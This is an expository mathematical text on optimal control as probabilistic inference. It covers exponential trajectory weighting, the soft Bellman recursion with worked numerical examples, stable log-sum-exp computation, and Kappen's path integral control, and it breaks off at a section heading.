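# Optimal control as probabilistic inference: exponential trajectory weights and the backward recursion for soft values

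## Weighting trajectories by the exponential of their cost

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time at the least total cost. Probabilistic inference works out how likely each possible explanation is, given some evidence. The two share much of their mathematics. Weighting each possible trajectory, or course of events, by the exponential of minus its cost makes low-cost trajectories probable and high-cost ones improbable. Finding a good way to act then becomes a matter of computing a probability distribution.

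Physicists, control engineers, economists and machine learning researchers all arrived at this construction, often without knowing of one another's work. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) trace what the five fields they cover have in common in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, researchers who fine-tune language models recently rediscovered the central formula, largely independently.

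### Control problems and the cost-to-go

The state s of a system is everything about its present condition that matters for its future. An action a is whatever the controller can choose at a given moment. In the rocket example that Blumenthal and colleagues use, the state includes position, velocity and remaining fuel, and the action is the thrust. After each action the system moves to a next state s′, in general with some randomness, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of these moves are the dynamics. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

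Running a policy from the start of a task to its end produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., s_T)

Each step has a cost c(s, a), the last state may also have a final cost, and the total cost C(τ) is the sum of these costs. Because both the policy and the dynamics may be random, a policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability of a trajectory τ is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by π(a_t | s_t) and by P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The classical control problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected total cost.

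Picking the cheapest action at each moment does not solve it, since a cheap action can lead somewhere expensive. Nor can one simply compare all the futures, because their number grows exponentially with time. The standard remedy, which Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, sets out compactly, is the cost-to-go v(s): the expected total cost from state s onward if every later choice is the best one. It obeys the Bellman equation,

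v(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + E[v(s′)] }

where the expectation runs over the next state. At the end of the task v is just the final cost. From there one can compute v one step earlier, then one step earlier again, back to the start. This is dynamic programming. Its awkward part is the minimum, which leaves an optimisation problem to solve at every state.

Much of the literature, especially in reinforcement learning, uses rewards instead of costs. A reward is a cost with its sign changed, r = -c, so maximising total reward is the same as minimising total cost.

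### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory do most of the work from here on. The entropy of a distribution q,

H(q) = -Σ q(x) log q(x)

measures how spread out it is. It is zero when q puts everything on one outcome, and it reaches its maximum, log k, when q spreads evenly over k outcomes. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy log 2, about 0.69.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions:

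KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

KL(q, p) is the average log-ratio of q to p over outcomes drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are equal. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t - 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over q turns the left side into -KL(q, p) and makes the right side at most zero. The order of the arguments matters, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under q but zero probability under p.

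The meaning of KL divergence is clearest from Sanov's theorem, which Blumenthal and colleagues derive. If we draw N samples from p, the probability that their frequencies look like q shrinks roughly as exp(-N KL(q, p)). A large divergence therefore means that samples from p would very rarely look like q by chance. KL divergence is also related to entropy. If p is uniform over k outcomes, KL(q, p) = log k - H(q), so penalizing divergence from the uniform distribution amounts to rewarding entropy.

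### The tilting result

Let p be a distribution over some set of outcomes x that describes how things go by default, and let C(x) be the cost of each outcome. Suppose a controller may replace p by any distribution q, but pays for the departure at a rate λ > 0, the temperature. The bill is

F(q) = E_q[C] + λ KL(q, p)

Exactly one distribution minimises it:

q*(x) = p(x) exp(-C(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(-C/λ)]

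and the minimum is -λ log Z. Everything that follows rests on this fact, and the proof takes a few lines. From the definition of q*,

log( q(x)/q*(x) ) = log( q(x)/p(x) ) + C(x)/λ + log Z

Average both sides over q and multiply by λ. The left side becomes λ KL(q, q*), and the right side becomes F(q) + λ log Z. Rearranged,

F(q) = -λ log Z + λ KL(q, q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. This completes the proof without calculus, and Dymetman derives several related theorems from the same argument. The result always holds on a finite set, and on an infinite set it is enough that the costs have a lower bound, so that Z stays finite.

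Multiplying a distribution by exp(-C/λ) and normalising is called exponential tilting. The result itself has several names. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits its two dual forms to Gibbs and to Donsker and Varadhan. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) cites Donsker and Varadhan's 1975 work and gives the cost-minimising version used here.

The last identity shows that the penalised cost is smallest at q* and that any other q exceeds this minimum by exactly λ KL(q, q*). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this excess as the regret of a candidate. If the controller cannot reach q*, perhaps because a neural network of a given size can only represent certain distributions, the best available q is the one with the smallest KL(q, q*). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, bases his analysis on treating the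 minimisation of a penalised cost as matching a target distribution.

### A coin with a price on heads

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. Heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. Left alone, the coin is fair. The controller may bias it in any way, paying the KL divergence from fairness, with λ = 1. The weights are ½·e^-1 for heads and ½ for tails, so the best probability of heads is

e^-1 / (1 + e^-1) ≈ 0.27

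At this bias the expected cost is 0.27 and the penalty is 0.11, for a total of 0.38. Leaving the coin alone gives a total of 0.50. Forcing tails every time reduces the expected cost to zero but raises the penalty to log 2, or 0.69, which is worse than leaving the coin alone. The best behaviour is random because removing the remaining randomness would add more to the penalty than it would save in expected cost.

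We can also obtain the same distribution without optimising anything. Suppose we toss the fair coin, keep every tails, keep each heads with probability e^-1 (about 0.37), and toss again whenever we reject a result. Heads then make up 0.37/1.37 of the kept results, which is again 0.27. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) proves that this works in general. If we draw from the default p and accept each draw with probability exp(-(C - C_min)/λ), where C_min is the lowest cost, the accepted draws follow q*. This is Bayesian inference if we treat p as the prior and exp(-C/λ) as the likelihood of some piece of evidence, because q* is then the posterior.

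The temperature decides how far the tilt goes. For the coin:

| Temperature λ | Best probability of heads | Minimum of expected cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.488 |

As λ goes to infinity, the penalty for departing from the default p dominates, so q* returns to p and the minimum approaches the average cost under p, which is 0.5 here. As λ goes to 0, the penalty vanishes, q* concentrates on the lowest-cost outcomes, and the minimum approaches C_min. Putting all the probability on one lowest-cost outcome x gives a total of C_min + λ log(1/p(x)), so the minimum exceeds C_min by at most λ log(1/p(x)). Between these limits, -λ log Z behaves like a softened minimum that stays between C_min and the average cost under p.

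When several outcomes share the lowest cost, the limit at zero temperature is the default distribution p conditioned on the outcome being one of them. Two outcomes with the same cost receive the same factor exp(-C/λ), so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under p at every temperature. Ortega and colleagues give the limit as an even split, which is right only if p gives the tied outcomes equal probabilities. Dymetman's paper on binary rewards has an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. The default gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, which become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 in the limit. With no penalty, any distribution over those three would minimise expected cost.

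One can also interpret the temperature λ as setting a limit on expected cost. Any q with the same expected cost as q* must have at least as large a divergence from p, because q* minimises F. So q* is the distribution closest to the default p among all those with the same expected cost, and lowering λ corresponds to requiring a lower expected cost.

### From one choice to whole trajectories

The proof never used the fact that x was a single outcome. Let x be an entire trajectory τ, and let p(τ) be the distribution over trajectories that results when the controller follows a default policy ρ, the reference policy. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, mention a stabilising controller as one possible reference and a uniform choice among actions as another. Tilting p by the total cost gives the desired trajectory distribution,

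p*(τ) = p(τ) exp(-C(τ)/λ) / Z

By the tilting result, p* minimizes the sum of expected total cost and λ times the divergence from p, among all distributions over trajectories. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same proof for trajectories in terms of rewards.

If a policy π and the reference ρ act in the same system, the dynamics appear in both trajectory probabilities and cancel in the ratio. As Bhole and colleagues note, the penalty then reduces to the expected sum over steps of log( π(a_t | s_t) / ρ(a_t | s_t) ). The penalty for departing from the reference therefore adds up step by step, like the ordinary costs. With a uniform reference, it becomes an entropy bonus at each step.

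Why the exponential, and not some other decreasing function of cost? Costs add up along a trajectory. For a weight w(C) to break into one factor per step, it must satisfy w(c_1 + c_2) = w(c_1) w(c_2), and the only decreasing functions that do so are the exponentials exp(-c/λ). A weight such as 1/(1 + C) also prefers cheap trajectories, but one cannot compute it a step at a time. With the exponential, p* is proportional to the probability of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by

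ρ(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(-c(s_t, a_t)/λ)

with one last factor for the final cost. Each factor involves only neighbouring states and the action between them.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, derive the same function from requirements on rewards. They require that rewards add, so that the reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. They also require that a more likely event always be more desirable. The reward of an event must then be a positive constant times the logarithm of its probability. This result depends mostly on the second requirement, which is a decision about how to model goals rather than a discovery about them. Their derivation also explains the word "temperature", because the resulting distribution has the form of the Gibbs distribution of statistical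 physics, with cost in place of energy. Conventions differ, and Bhole and colleagues, for instance, write λ for the inverse of the temperature.

Two tosses of Todorov's coin illustrate how the factors multiply. With λ = 1 and the total cost equal to the number of heads, the four sequences have weights proportional to 1 for two tails, e^-1 for each mixed sequence, and e^-2 for two heads. Normalised, these are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, the same probabilities as for two tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.27.

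In a system without randomness, and with a uniform reference, p* is simply a ranking by cost. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes this case: the trajectory with the highest total reward is the most probable, and the others fall off exponentially. (When the dynamics are random, p* tilts the chance events as well as the actions, a serious complication that needs its own treatment.)

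p* ranks complete trajectories, but an agent partway through a task needs probabilities for its next action given its current state. The factor for the current step does not supply them, because it contains only the immediate cost. Suppose one action costs 0 now and 5 later, while another costs 1 now and nothing afterwards. At λ = 1, with both actions equally likely by default, the immediate factors give the first action a probability of 0.73, but p* gives the second a probability of 0.98. This difficulty did not appear in the coin example because one toss has no effect on the next. In general, the right probability for an action depends on the combined weight of every trajectory that could follow it, and the number of those trajectories grows exponentially with the time remaining. The agent therefore needs a way to compute its next action's probabilities under p* without listing them all.

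## The backward recursion for soft values, worked by hand

The agent can avoid listing the trajectories by working backwards from the end of the task. Suppose for now that the dynamics are deterministic, so action a in state s always leads to state f(s, a). Suppose also that the task starts in a fixed state s_0 and lasts T steps, with a cost c_t(s, a) at each step and a final cost c_T(s).

### From combined weights to soft values

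Let W_t(s) be the combined weight of everything that can still happen from state s at time t, that is, the average of exp(-remaining cost/λ) when the controller follows the reference policy ρ. At the end only the final cost remains, so W_T(s) = exp(-c_T(s)/λ). At any earlier time, all the continuations that begin with the same action a share the factor ρ(a | s) exp(-c_t(s, a)/λ). Taking that factor outside the sum leaves the combined weight of the next state:

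W_t(s) = Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-c_t(s, a)/λ) W_{t+1}(f(s, a))

This is only the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), applied once per time step. *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (2025) applies it the same way to sum over all hidden sequences consistent with the observed data. Replacing that sum with a maximum gives the Viterbi recursion, which finds the single most probable sequence.

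The weights become tiny as costs grow, so it is easier to work with V_t(s) = -λ log W_t(s), which has the units of a cost. In these terms the recursion is

V_T(s) = c_T(s)

Q_t(s, a) = c_t(s, a) + V_{t+1}(f(s, a))

V_t(s) = -λ log Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-Q_t(s, a)/λ)

V is the soft value function, and Q is the soft Q-function, which gives the soft cost-to-go once the first action is fixed. The recursion differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the last line, where a softened minimum over actions replaces the minimum. By the tilting result, V_t(s) is the smallest achievable sum of the expected remaining cost and λ times the remaining divergence from ρ.

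The policy follows at once. Under p*, the probability of action a in state s is that action's share of the combined weight:

π_t(a | s) = ρ(a | s) exp((V_t(s) - Q_t(s, a))/λ)

These probabilities sum to one by the definition of V. An action is more probable than under the reference if its Q is below V, and less probable if its Q is above V.

### Why the action probabilities multiply to p*

To check that this policy really reproduces p*, substitute the definition of Q into it. The probability of the action taken at step t is

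ρ(a_t | s_t) exp((V_t(s_t) - c_t(s_t, a_t) - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}))/λ)

Now multiply over all the steps of a trajectory. Each intermediate value appears twice, once with a minus sign from the step that leads into the state and once with a plus sign from the step that leaves it, so they all cancel. Only the first and the last survive, and the last is the final cost. What remains is

[Π_t ρ(a_t | s_t)] · exp((V_0(s_0) - C(τ))/λ)

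The product in brackets is p(τ), the trajectory's probability under the reference policy. Since exp(-V_0(s_0)/λ) is W_0(s_0), the average weight of all trajectories, it equals the normalising constant Z. The whole expression is p(τ) exp(-C(τ)/λ)/Z, which is p*(τ). (If the starting state is random, the equality holds for each starting state separately. Tilting would also make the cheap starting states more likely, and no policy can do that.)

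Taking logarithms gives an identity that holds along every trajectory:

V_0(s_0) = C(τ) + λ Σ_t log( π_t(a_t | s_t) / ρ(a_t | s_t) )

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) stress in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* that an identity of this kind holds for any action sequence, including ones the optimal policy would almost never produce. They also prove a converse, that a policy and a value function satisfying the one-step version for every state and action must be the optimal pair.

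### Four trajectories

A two-step task illustrates this with numbers. The agent first goes left or right. Left costs 1 and leads to a state where both actions cost 0. Right costs 0 and leads to a state where the two actions cost 0.8 and 6. There is no final cost, the reference policy is uniform, and λ = 1.

Start with the second step. After left, both actions have Q = 0, so V = 0. After right,

V = -log(½·e^-0.8 + ½·e^-6) ≈ 1.49

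At the start, then, Q(left) = 1 + 0 = 1 and Q(right) = 0 + 1.49 = 1.49. The probability of going left is

e^-1 / (e^-1 + e^-1.49) ≈ 0.62

and the soft value of the start is 1.21. Listing the trajectories confirms these figures. Each has probability ¼ under the reference, so only the exponentials matter:

| Trajectory | Total cost | exp(-cost) | Probability under p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then first action | 1 | 0.368 | 0.310 |
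| Left, then second action | 1 | 0.368 | 0.310 |
| Right, then cheap action | 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.378 |
| Right, then costly action | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The two left trajectories together have probability 0.62, which matches the recursion's result. The identity from the proof also holds. Cost plus summed log-ratio is 1.21 for both the lowest-cost trajectory (0.8 + 0.41) and the highest-cost one (6 − 4.79).

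The agent usually goes left, even though the single most probable trajectory goes right, because going left collects the weight of two fairly good trajectories and going right collects the weight of one slightly better one. The penalty also explains this result. After left, the reference policy is already as good as any other, so the agent incurs no penalty. After right, the reference policy takes the high-cost action half the time. To avoid that action, the agent must put nearly all the probability on the other one, which adds a penalty of nearly log 2, or 0.69, and 0.8 + 0.69 gives the 1.49 found above.

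Soft values thus favour states with many good continuations, and how strongly they do so depends on the temperature λ. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for avoiding the high-cost action, λ log 2, is only 0.07, so Q(right) falls to 0.87 and the probability of going left drops to about 0.21. The two directions are equally likely when this penalty equals the 0.2 reduction in cost from going right, at λ ≈ 0.29.

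### How much work the recursion saves

With k actions and T steps, there are k^T action sequences. If the system has S states, the recursion computes only S·k·T values of Q. For 1,000 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, that is 200,000 values, compared with about 10^30 trajectories. The recursion reduces computation only when trajectories meet in a shared state, because it computes that state's value once for all of them. In the four-trajectory example, no two trajectories meet, so there is no reduction. There is also none when the state records the whole history, because the number of states then grows as fast as the number of trajectories.

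The recursion suits road networks because many routes pass through the same junction. Transport researchers use it in a model of route choice called recursive logit. Older models treat each whole path as one alternative, and *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes recursive logit's advantage over them as avoiding the need to list paths. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) checks the equivalence of the two approaches on a small network without loops. Backward induction gives a value at each node, and the resulting link choices produce the same path probabilities as comparing every path directly.

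One could also soften the minimum once, over whole trajectories, instead of at each step of the recursion. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) considers both options for a general family of smoothed maxima, and notes that smoothing each local step always keeps the computation tractable. For the log-sum-exp, both options give the same answer, because the recursion returns exactly -λ log Z.

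### Computing a log-sum-exp safely

A direct implementation of the formula for V can fail at low temperatures. In the example at λ = 0.001, the better action after going right contributes exp(-800). The smallest positive number in double precision is about exp(-744), so a computer rounds both exponentials to zero, takes the logarithm of zero and returns an infinite cost instead of the correct value, 0.8007.

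The remedy is to subtract the smallest Q first. With m = min_a Q(s, a),

V(s) = m - λ log Σ_a ρ(a | s) exp(-(Q(s, a) - m)/λ)

which is algebraically the same. Now every exponential lies between 0 and 1 and the best action contributes exactly 1. For a uniform reference the sum can no longer vanish, and any term that still underflows is too small to matter. (If the reference gives some actions extremely small probabilities, it is safer to put log ρ inside the exponent before choosing the shift.) Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, analyse the rounding errors and find the shifted formula about as accurate as the direct one where the direct one works at all. They add two refinements:

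- When one term dominates, the others may disappear on being added to 1. Standard libraries have a function, log1p, that computes log(1 + x) accurately for small x.
- For the policy, it is usually more accurate to divide each shifted exponential by their sum than to compute exp((V - Q)/λ), because an absolute error in the exponent becomes a relative error in the probability.

Underflow and overflow are a bigger problem in the low-precision arithmetic common in machine learning. In 16-bit half precision, exp(x) underflows when x is below about -16.6 and overflows when x is above 11, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

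### Entropy bonuses and other references

Many papers reward entropy and never mention a reference policy. For k actions and a uniform reference, the relation between divergence and entropy gives

expected cost + λ·KL = expected cost - λ·entropy + λ log k

at each step. Over T steps the two objectives differ by the constant Tλ log k and have the same optimal policy. In the recursion, the only change is that the factor 1/k disappears from the sum. The soft values shift down accordingly, and in the example the value of the start becomes 1.21 - 2 log 2 = -0.17. A negative cost-to-go looks odd when no action has a negative cost, but it only means that the entropy bonus exceeds the expected cost.

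The difference is constant only if every state offers the same number of actions and every trajectory has the same length. Suppose the state after left offered ten free actions instead of two. With a uniform reference, the probability of going left stays at 0.62, because the default policy still chooses only free actions there. With an entropy bonus, it rises to 0.89, because there are now ten good trajectories on the left. The probability therefore depends on the proportion of good continuations under a uniform reference, and on their number under an entropy bonus. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) lets the modeller choose between these by penalising a route by an adjustable multiple of the logarithm of the number of outgoing links at each junction. A multiple of zero corresponds to the entropy bonus, and a multiple of one (at λ = 1) to the uniform reference.

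A non-uniform reference needs no separate theory either. Because

ρ(a | s) exp(-c(s, a)/λ) = exp(-(c(s, a) - λ log ρ(a | s))/λ)

one can add -λ log ρ(a | s) to each cost and use the entropy-bonus form. Levine relies on this when he assumes a uniform distribution over actions without loss of generality. If the reference in the example goes right nine times in ten at the first step, the adjustment adds 2.30 to the cost of left and 0.11 to the cost of right, and the probability of going left falls from 0.62 to 0.15. The adjusted costs depend on λ, so changing the temperature means computing them again.

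An action to which the reference gives zero probability acquires an infinite cost and stays excluded at every temperature. This matters when the reference is itself a trained model. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models*, use the recursion to analyse a system that designs molecules by removing noise from a graph in small steps. The action is the choice of the next graph, which makes the dynamics deterministic, and the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a set of actions has probability p under the reference, and each action in it beats every action outside it by at least Δ in soft value. Zhu and colleagues show that the optimal policy gives the set a probability of at least

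p·e^(Δ/λ) / (p·e^(Δ/λ) + 1 - p)

For p = 0.01 and Δ = 5λ this is already 0.60. For p = 0 it is zero, however good the actions are.

### Discounting and tasks without an end

For tasks that may go on forever, reinforcement learning usually discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ V(f(s, a))

with V and the policy computed from Q as before. The discount applies to the penalties as well as to the costs, because V contains both. As a result, the action probabilities no longer multiply to a trajectory distribution tilted by its discounted cost. In the example with γ = 0.5, the recursion gives left a probability of 0.44, while tilting the four trajectories by their discounted costs gives 0.51. The recursion prices steering at λ in the first step but in effect at γλ in the second, and no single temperature for the whole trajectory can match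 that.

Levine interprets the discount as a probability 1 - γ, at every step, of moving to an absorbing state where nothing more happens. This makes even deterministic dynamics random. The discounted recursion averages values over this chance event, whereas exact tilting of trajectories would average the exponentials of those values. This difference becomes important for random dynamics in general.

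If there is no last step, the backward pass can start from any bounded guess for V and apply the recursion to all states repeatedly. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d at every state. Their Q values then differ by at most γd. Raising every Q by γd raises the soft minimum by exactly γd, and raising any single Q never lowers it, so the new values also differ by at most γd. The recursion is therefore a contraction, and with bounded costs it has exactly one fixed point, to which repeated passes converge from any bounded start. With γ = 0.9, 66 passes reduce the initial error by a factor of at least 1,000. The resulting policy depends on the state but not on the time.

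Nachum and colleagues prove this for the entropy bonus, and *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) gives the argument for a general reference policy. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) extends it to continuous states and actions and shows that the optimal policy is unique at every positive temperature.

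Without a discount or a fixed horizon, the recursion may have no finite solution. Take a state with three actions, two of which return to the same state at a cost of 0.5 while the third ends the task at no cost, and let λ = 1. Under an entropy bonus, an agent that loops forever and chooses evenly between the two loops incurs a cost of 0.5 per step but receives a bonus of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Its net gain grows without limit, so the recursion has no finite solution. With a uniform reference, the same state has a soft value of 0.58, because no policy receives a bonus for departing from the reference. *Will it Blend?* (2018) sketches an argument that soft value iteration still converges without a discount, provided that some policies are certain to finish the task eventually.

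### The ordinary Bellman equation at zero temperature

The earlier bounds on the softened minimum apply at every state. With k actions and a uniform reference, they become

min_a Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) ≤ min_a Q(s, a) + λ log k

As λ goes to 0, the gap closes and the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. The gaps at each step add up, so the soft value of the starting state exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most Tλ log k over T steps, or λ log k/(1 - γ) with discount factor γ.

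For a general reference, λ log k becomes λ log(1/ρ(a* | s)), where a* is the best action, so the limit depends on a* having positive probability under the reference. Jhaveri and colleagues show how this can fail when actions are continuous. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 for exactly ½ and 0 otherwise. Under a uniform reference, ½ has probability zero, so the soft value is 0 at every temperature and never approaches the best possible reward.

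A soft value close to the optimum is not the same thing as a policy close to the optimum, because the soft value also contains the penalty. In the four-trajectory example the lowest possible cost is 0.8, and the two excesses behave quite differently:

| Temperature λ | Probability of left | Soft value minus 0.8 | Expected cost minus 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.414 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.115 | 0.043 |
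| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.0071 |
| 0.025 | 0.0007 | 0.035 | 0.00013 |

Halving λ from 0.05 to 0.025 roughly halves the excess in soft value but cuts the excess in expected cost by a factor of about fifty. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this pattern is general for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. The loss in expected reward shrinks exponentially in 1/λ, up to polynomial factors, at a rate set by how far the best suboptimal action falls short of the optimal one. Earlier work had bounded this loss by a multiple of λ. A moderately low temperature may therefore add very little to the expected cost, unless some suboptimal action is almost as good as the best.

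When several policies are optimal, the soft policy converges to one of them as the temperature λ goes to zero. Müller and Cayci identify it as the optimal policy with the smallest total discounted divergence from the reference. This policy may give equally good actions different probabilities. If two actions tie on cost but one leads to states where the agent must depart further from the reference, the policy favours the other. The difference in future penalties is proportional to λ, so it still affects the action probabilities after being divided by λ in the exponent. In a three-state example, Jhaveri and colleagues found that the learned policy settled on one of two equally good actions as the temperature fell. To prevent this, they use two temperatures, a lower one for computing Q and a higher one for choosing actions. If both temperatures go to zero and the ratio of the lower to the higher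 does too, the policy converges, for finite action sets, to the reference restricted to the optimal actions. With a uniform reference, each optimal action is then equally likely.

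## The logarithmic transformation in continuous time, from Schrödinger to path integral control

The recursion in the previous section ran in discrete steps, and each action led to one known state. Physicists arrived at the exponential weighting by studying uncontrolled particles that move continuously and at random.

### Schrödinger's question about particles

In 1931 Erwin Schrödinger considered a large number of independent particles that diffuse, as ink does in water. An observer measures their distribution at the start and again later, and the second distribution differs from the one diffusion would normally produce. This is improbable but possible, because each particle moves at random. Schrödinger asked how, given that this happened, the particles most likely got from the first distribution to the second. Chetrite and Muratore-Ginanneschi (2021), who translate his paper in *E. Schrödinger's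 1931 paper "On the Reversal of the Laws of Nature"*, say it inspired Kolmogorov's work on the time reversal of random processes, among other results.

Sanov's theorem implies that the most likely trajectory distribution matching both observations is the one with the smallest KL divergence from free diffusion. For example, suppose 1,000 particles start evenly split between two places, A and B, and each normally has a 10% chance of changing place in a single time step. We would expect 50 to move each way and the split to stay even, but the observer finds 800 at A and 200 at B. In the most likely history, about 304 particles moved from B to A and only about 4 moved from A to B, compared with the usual 50. The share of particles on each route is its default share times one factor for the starting place and one for the final place, so the most likely distribution is an exponential tilt of the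 default whose cost depends only on those two places.

Blumenthal and colleagues show that, in continuous time, the density of particles at any intermediate moment is a product of two functions. One carries information backward from the final observation, and the other carries it forward from the initial one. Neither function is known in advance. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds both by guessing the first, computing the second from it, using the second to correct the first, and repeating until the density matches both observations.

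If the system starts at a known point and a terminal cost replaces the required final density, the backward function alone is enough. Control theory took up this simpler case.

### From exit probabilities to control

Kappen (2005), in *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, traces the logarithmic substitution v = -λ log z to Schrödinger, who used it to relate the Hamilton–Jacobi equation of classical mechanics to his wave equation. Kappen names the mathematician Wendell Fleming as the first to use the substitution in control.

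Fleming (1978), in *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control*, applied the logarithmic transformation to the probability that a randomly moving system leaves a region. This probability satisfies a linear equation, and its negative logarithm, suitably scaled, satisfies the cost-to-go equation for a problem in which a controller must produce the same event with the least effort. Fleming's summary from the same year, *Optimal Control of Markov Diffusion Processes*, describes using control methods to estimate the probability that a system stays inside a region for a given time. Such estimates matter most when the noise is weak and the event is rare. Charles Holland had similarly written the lowest energy level of a quantum system as the minimum average cost in a control problem in 1977.

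Fleming and Holland used control theory to study probabilities and energies. Kappen, a physicist, conversely used probabilities to solve control problems. Makasu and Lefebvre report that Whittle had already stated, in 1982, the condition under which the transformation makes the control equation linear. Kappen's 2005 letter and its longer companion, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, added a practical method of computing the solution by simulation.

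### A nonlinear equation that becomes linear

Take a one-dimensional state x that moves according to

dx = (b(x) + u) dt + dξ

Here b(x) is the passive dynamics, the drift of the system without any control. The control is u, and dξ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance ν dt. The function b can be as complicated as one likes, but the control must enter linearly. (Engineers call such systems control-affine.) The cost has a part that depends on the state, which can also be anything, and a part that is quadratic in the control:

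expected cost = E[ ∫ (c(x) + ½Ru²) dt + c_T(x_T) ]

Let v(x, t) be the ordinary cost-to-go. Over a short time dt the Bellman equation reads

v(x, t) = min over u of { (c(x) + ½Ru²) dt + E[v(x + dx, t + dt)] }

Now expand the expectation to first order in dt. The second derivative of v contributes too, because the average of dξ² is ν dt, which is of the same order as dt. The result is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

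-∂v/∂t = min over u of { c + ½Ru² + (b + u) v′ + ½ν v″ }

where primes denote derivatives with respect to x. The minimum is at u = -v′/R, so the best control pushes toward lower cost-to-go, harder where the slope is steep or control is cheap. Putting this back in gives

-∂v/∂t = c + b v′ - v′²/(2R) + ½ν v″

The squared slope makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve. Now substitute v = -λ log z, for which v′ = -λ z′/z and v″ = -λ z″/z + λ(z′/z)². Two terms now contain (z′/z)²:

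- -(λ²/2R)(z′/z)², from the control
- +(λν/2)(z′/z)², from the noise

They cancel for every z exactly when λ = νR. After multiplication by z/λ, what remains is

∂z/∂t = (c/λ) z - b z′ - ½ν z″, with z(x, T) = exp(-c_T(x)/λ)

This equation is linear in z. The designer can no longer choose the temperature λ freely, because the noise and the control penalty together determine it.

In one dimension a suitable λ always exists. In several dimensions ν and R are matrices, a matrix B describes how the control acts on the state, and the condition becomes

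ν = λ B R⁻¹ Bᵀ

This restriction requires noise and control to act in the same directions, and control costs to be lower where the noise is larger. If one of two motors has four times the noise variance of the other, the same effort on the noisier motor must have a quarter of the control cost. Control cannot act in a direction without noise. Kappen notes that many mechanical systems naturally satisfy the first requirement. Forces and the noise in them both change the velocity, while the position changes only through the velocity.

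The second requirement is harder to justify. Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010), in *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it would be unreasonable to penalize a control component heavily when it is unreliable anyway. That may be a fair way to choose a cost whose only purpose is to keep the controls moderate, but it does not justify the requirement when the cost represents fuel or money, because the price of fuel does not fall when the engine gets noisier.

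### An average over uncontrolled paths

A linear equation of this kind has a solution in the form of an average, the Feynman–Kac formula:

z(x, t) = E_0[ exp( -(1/λ) ( ∫ c(x_s) ds + c_T(x_T) ) ) ]

The integral runs from t to T, and E_0 averages over random paths that start at x and follow the passive dynamics with no control. To check the formula, split off the first instant:

z(x, t) = exp(-c(x) dt/λ) · E_0[z(x + dx, t + dt)]

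Expanding this to first order in dt gives the linear equation. The same step produced the recursion for the combined weight W in discrete time.

Kappen also gives a physical picture. Many particles start at x, then drift and diffuse. During each short interval dt, each particle is removed with probability c(x) dt/λ, so particles are more likely to be lost where the cost is high. Then z is the average of exp(-c_T/λ) at the end, with each lost particle counting as zero.

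Once z is known, so is the best control. From u = -v′/R and λ = νR,

u = ν z′/z

which is ν times the slope of log z. The advantage lies in the amount of computation. Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation on a grid with 100 points per dimension takes 10^12 points for a six-dimensional state, at every time step. The average needs no grid, and simulation can estimate it from the one state the system is actually in.

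### Why the control cost is a KL divergence

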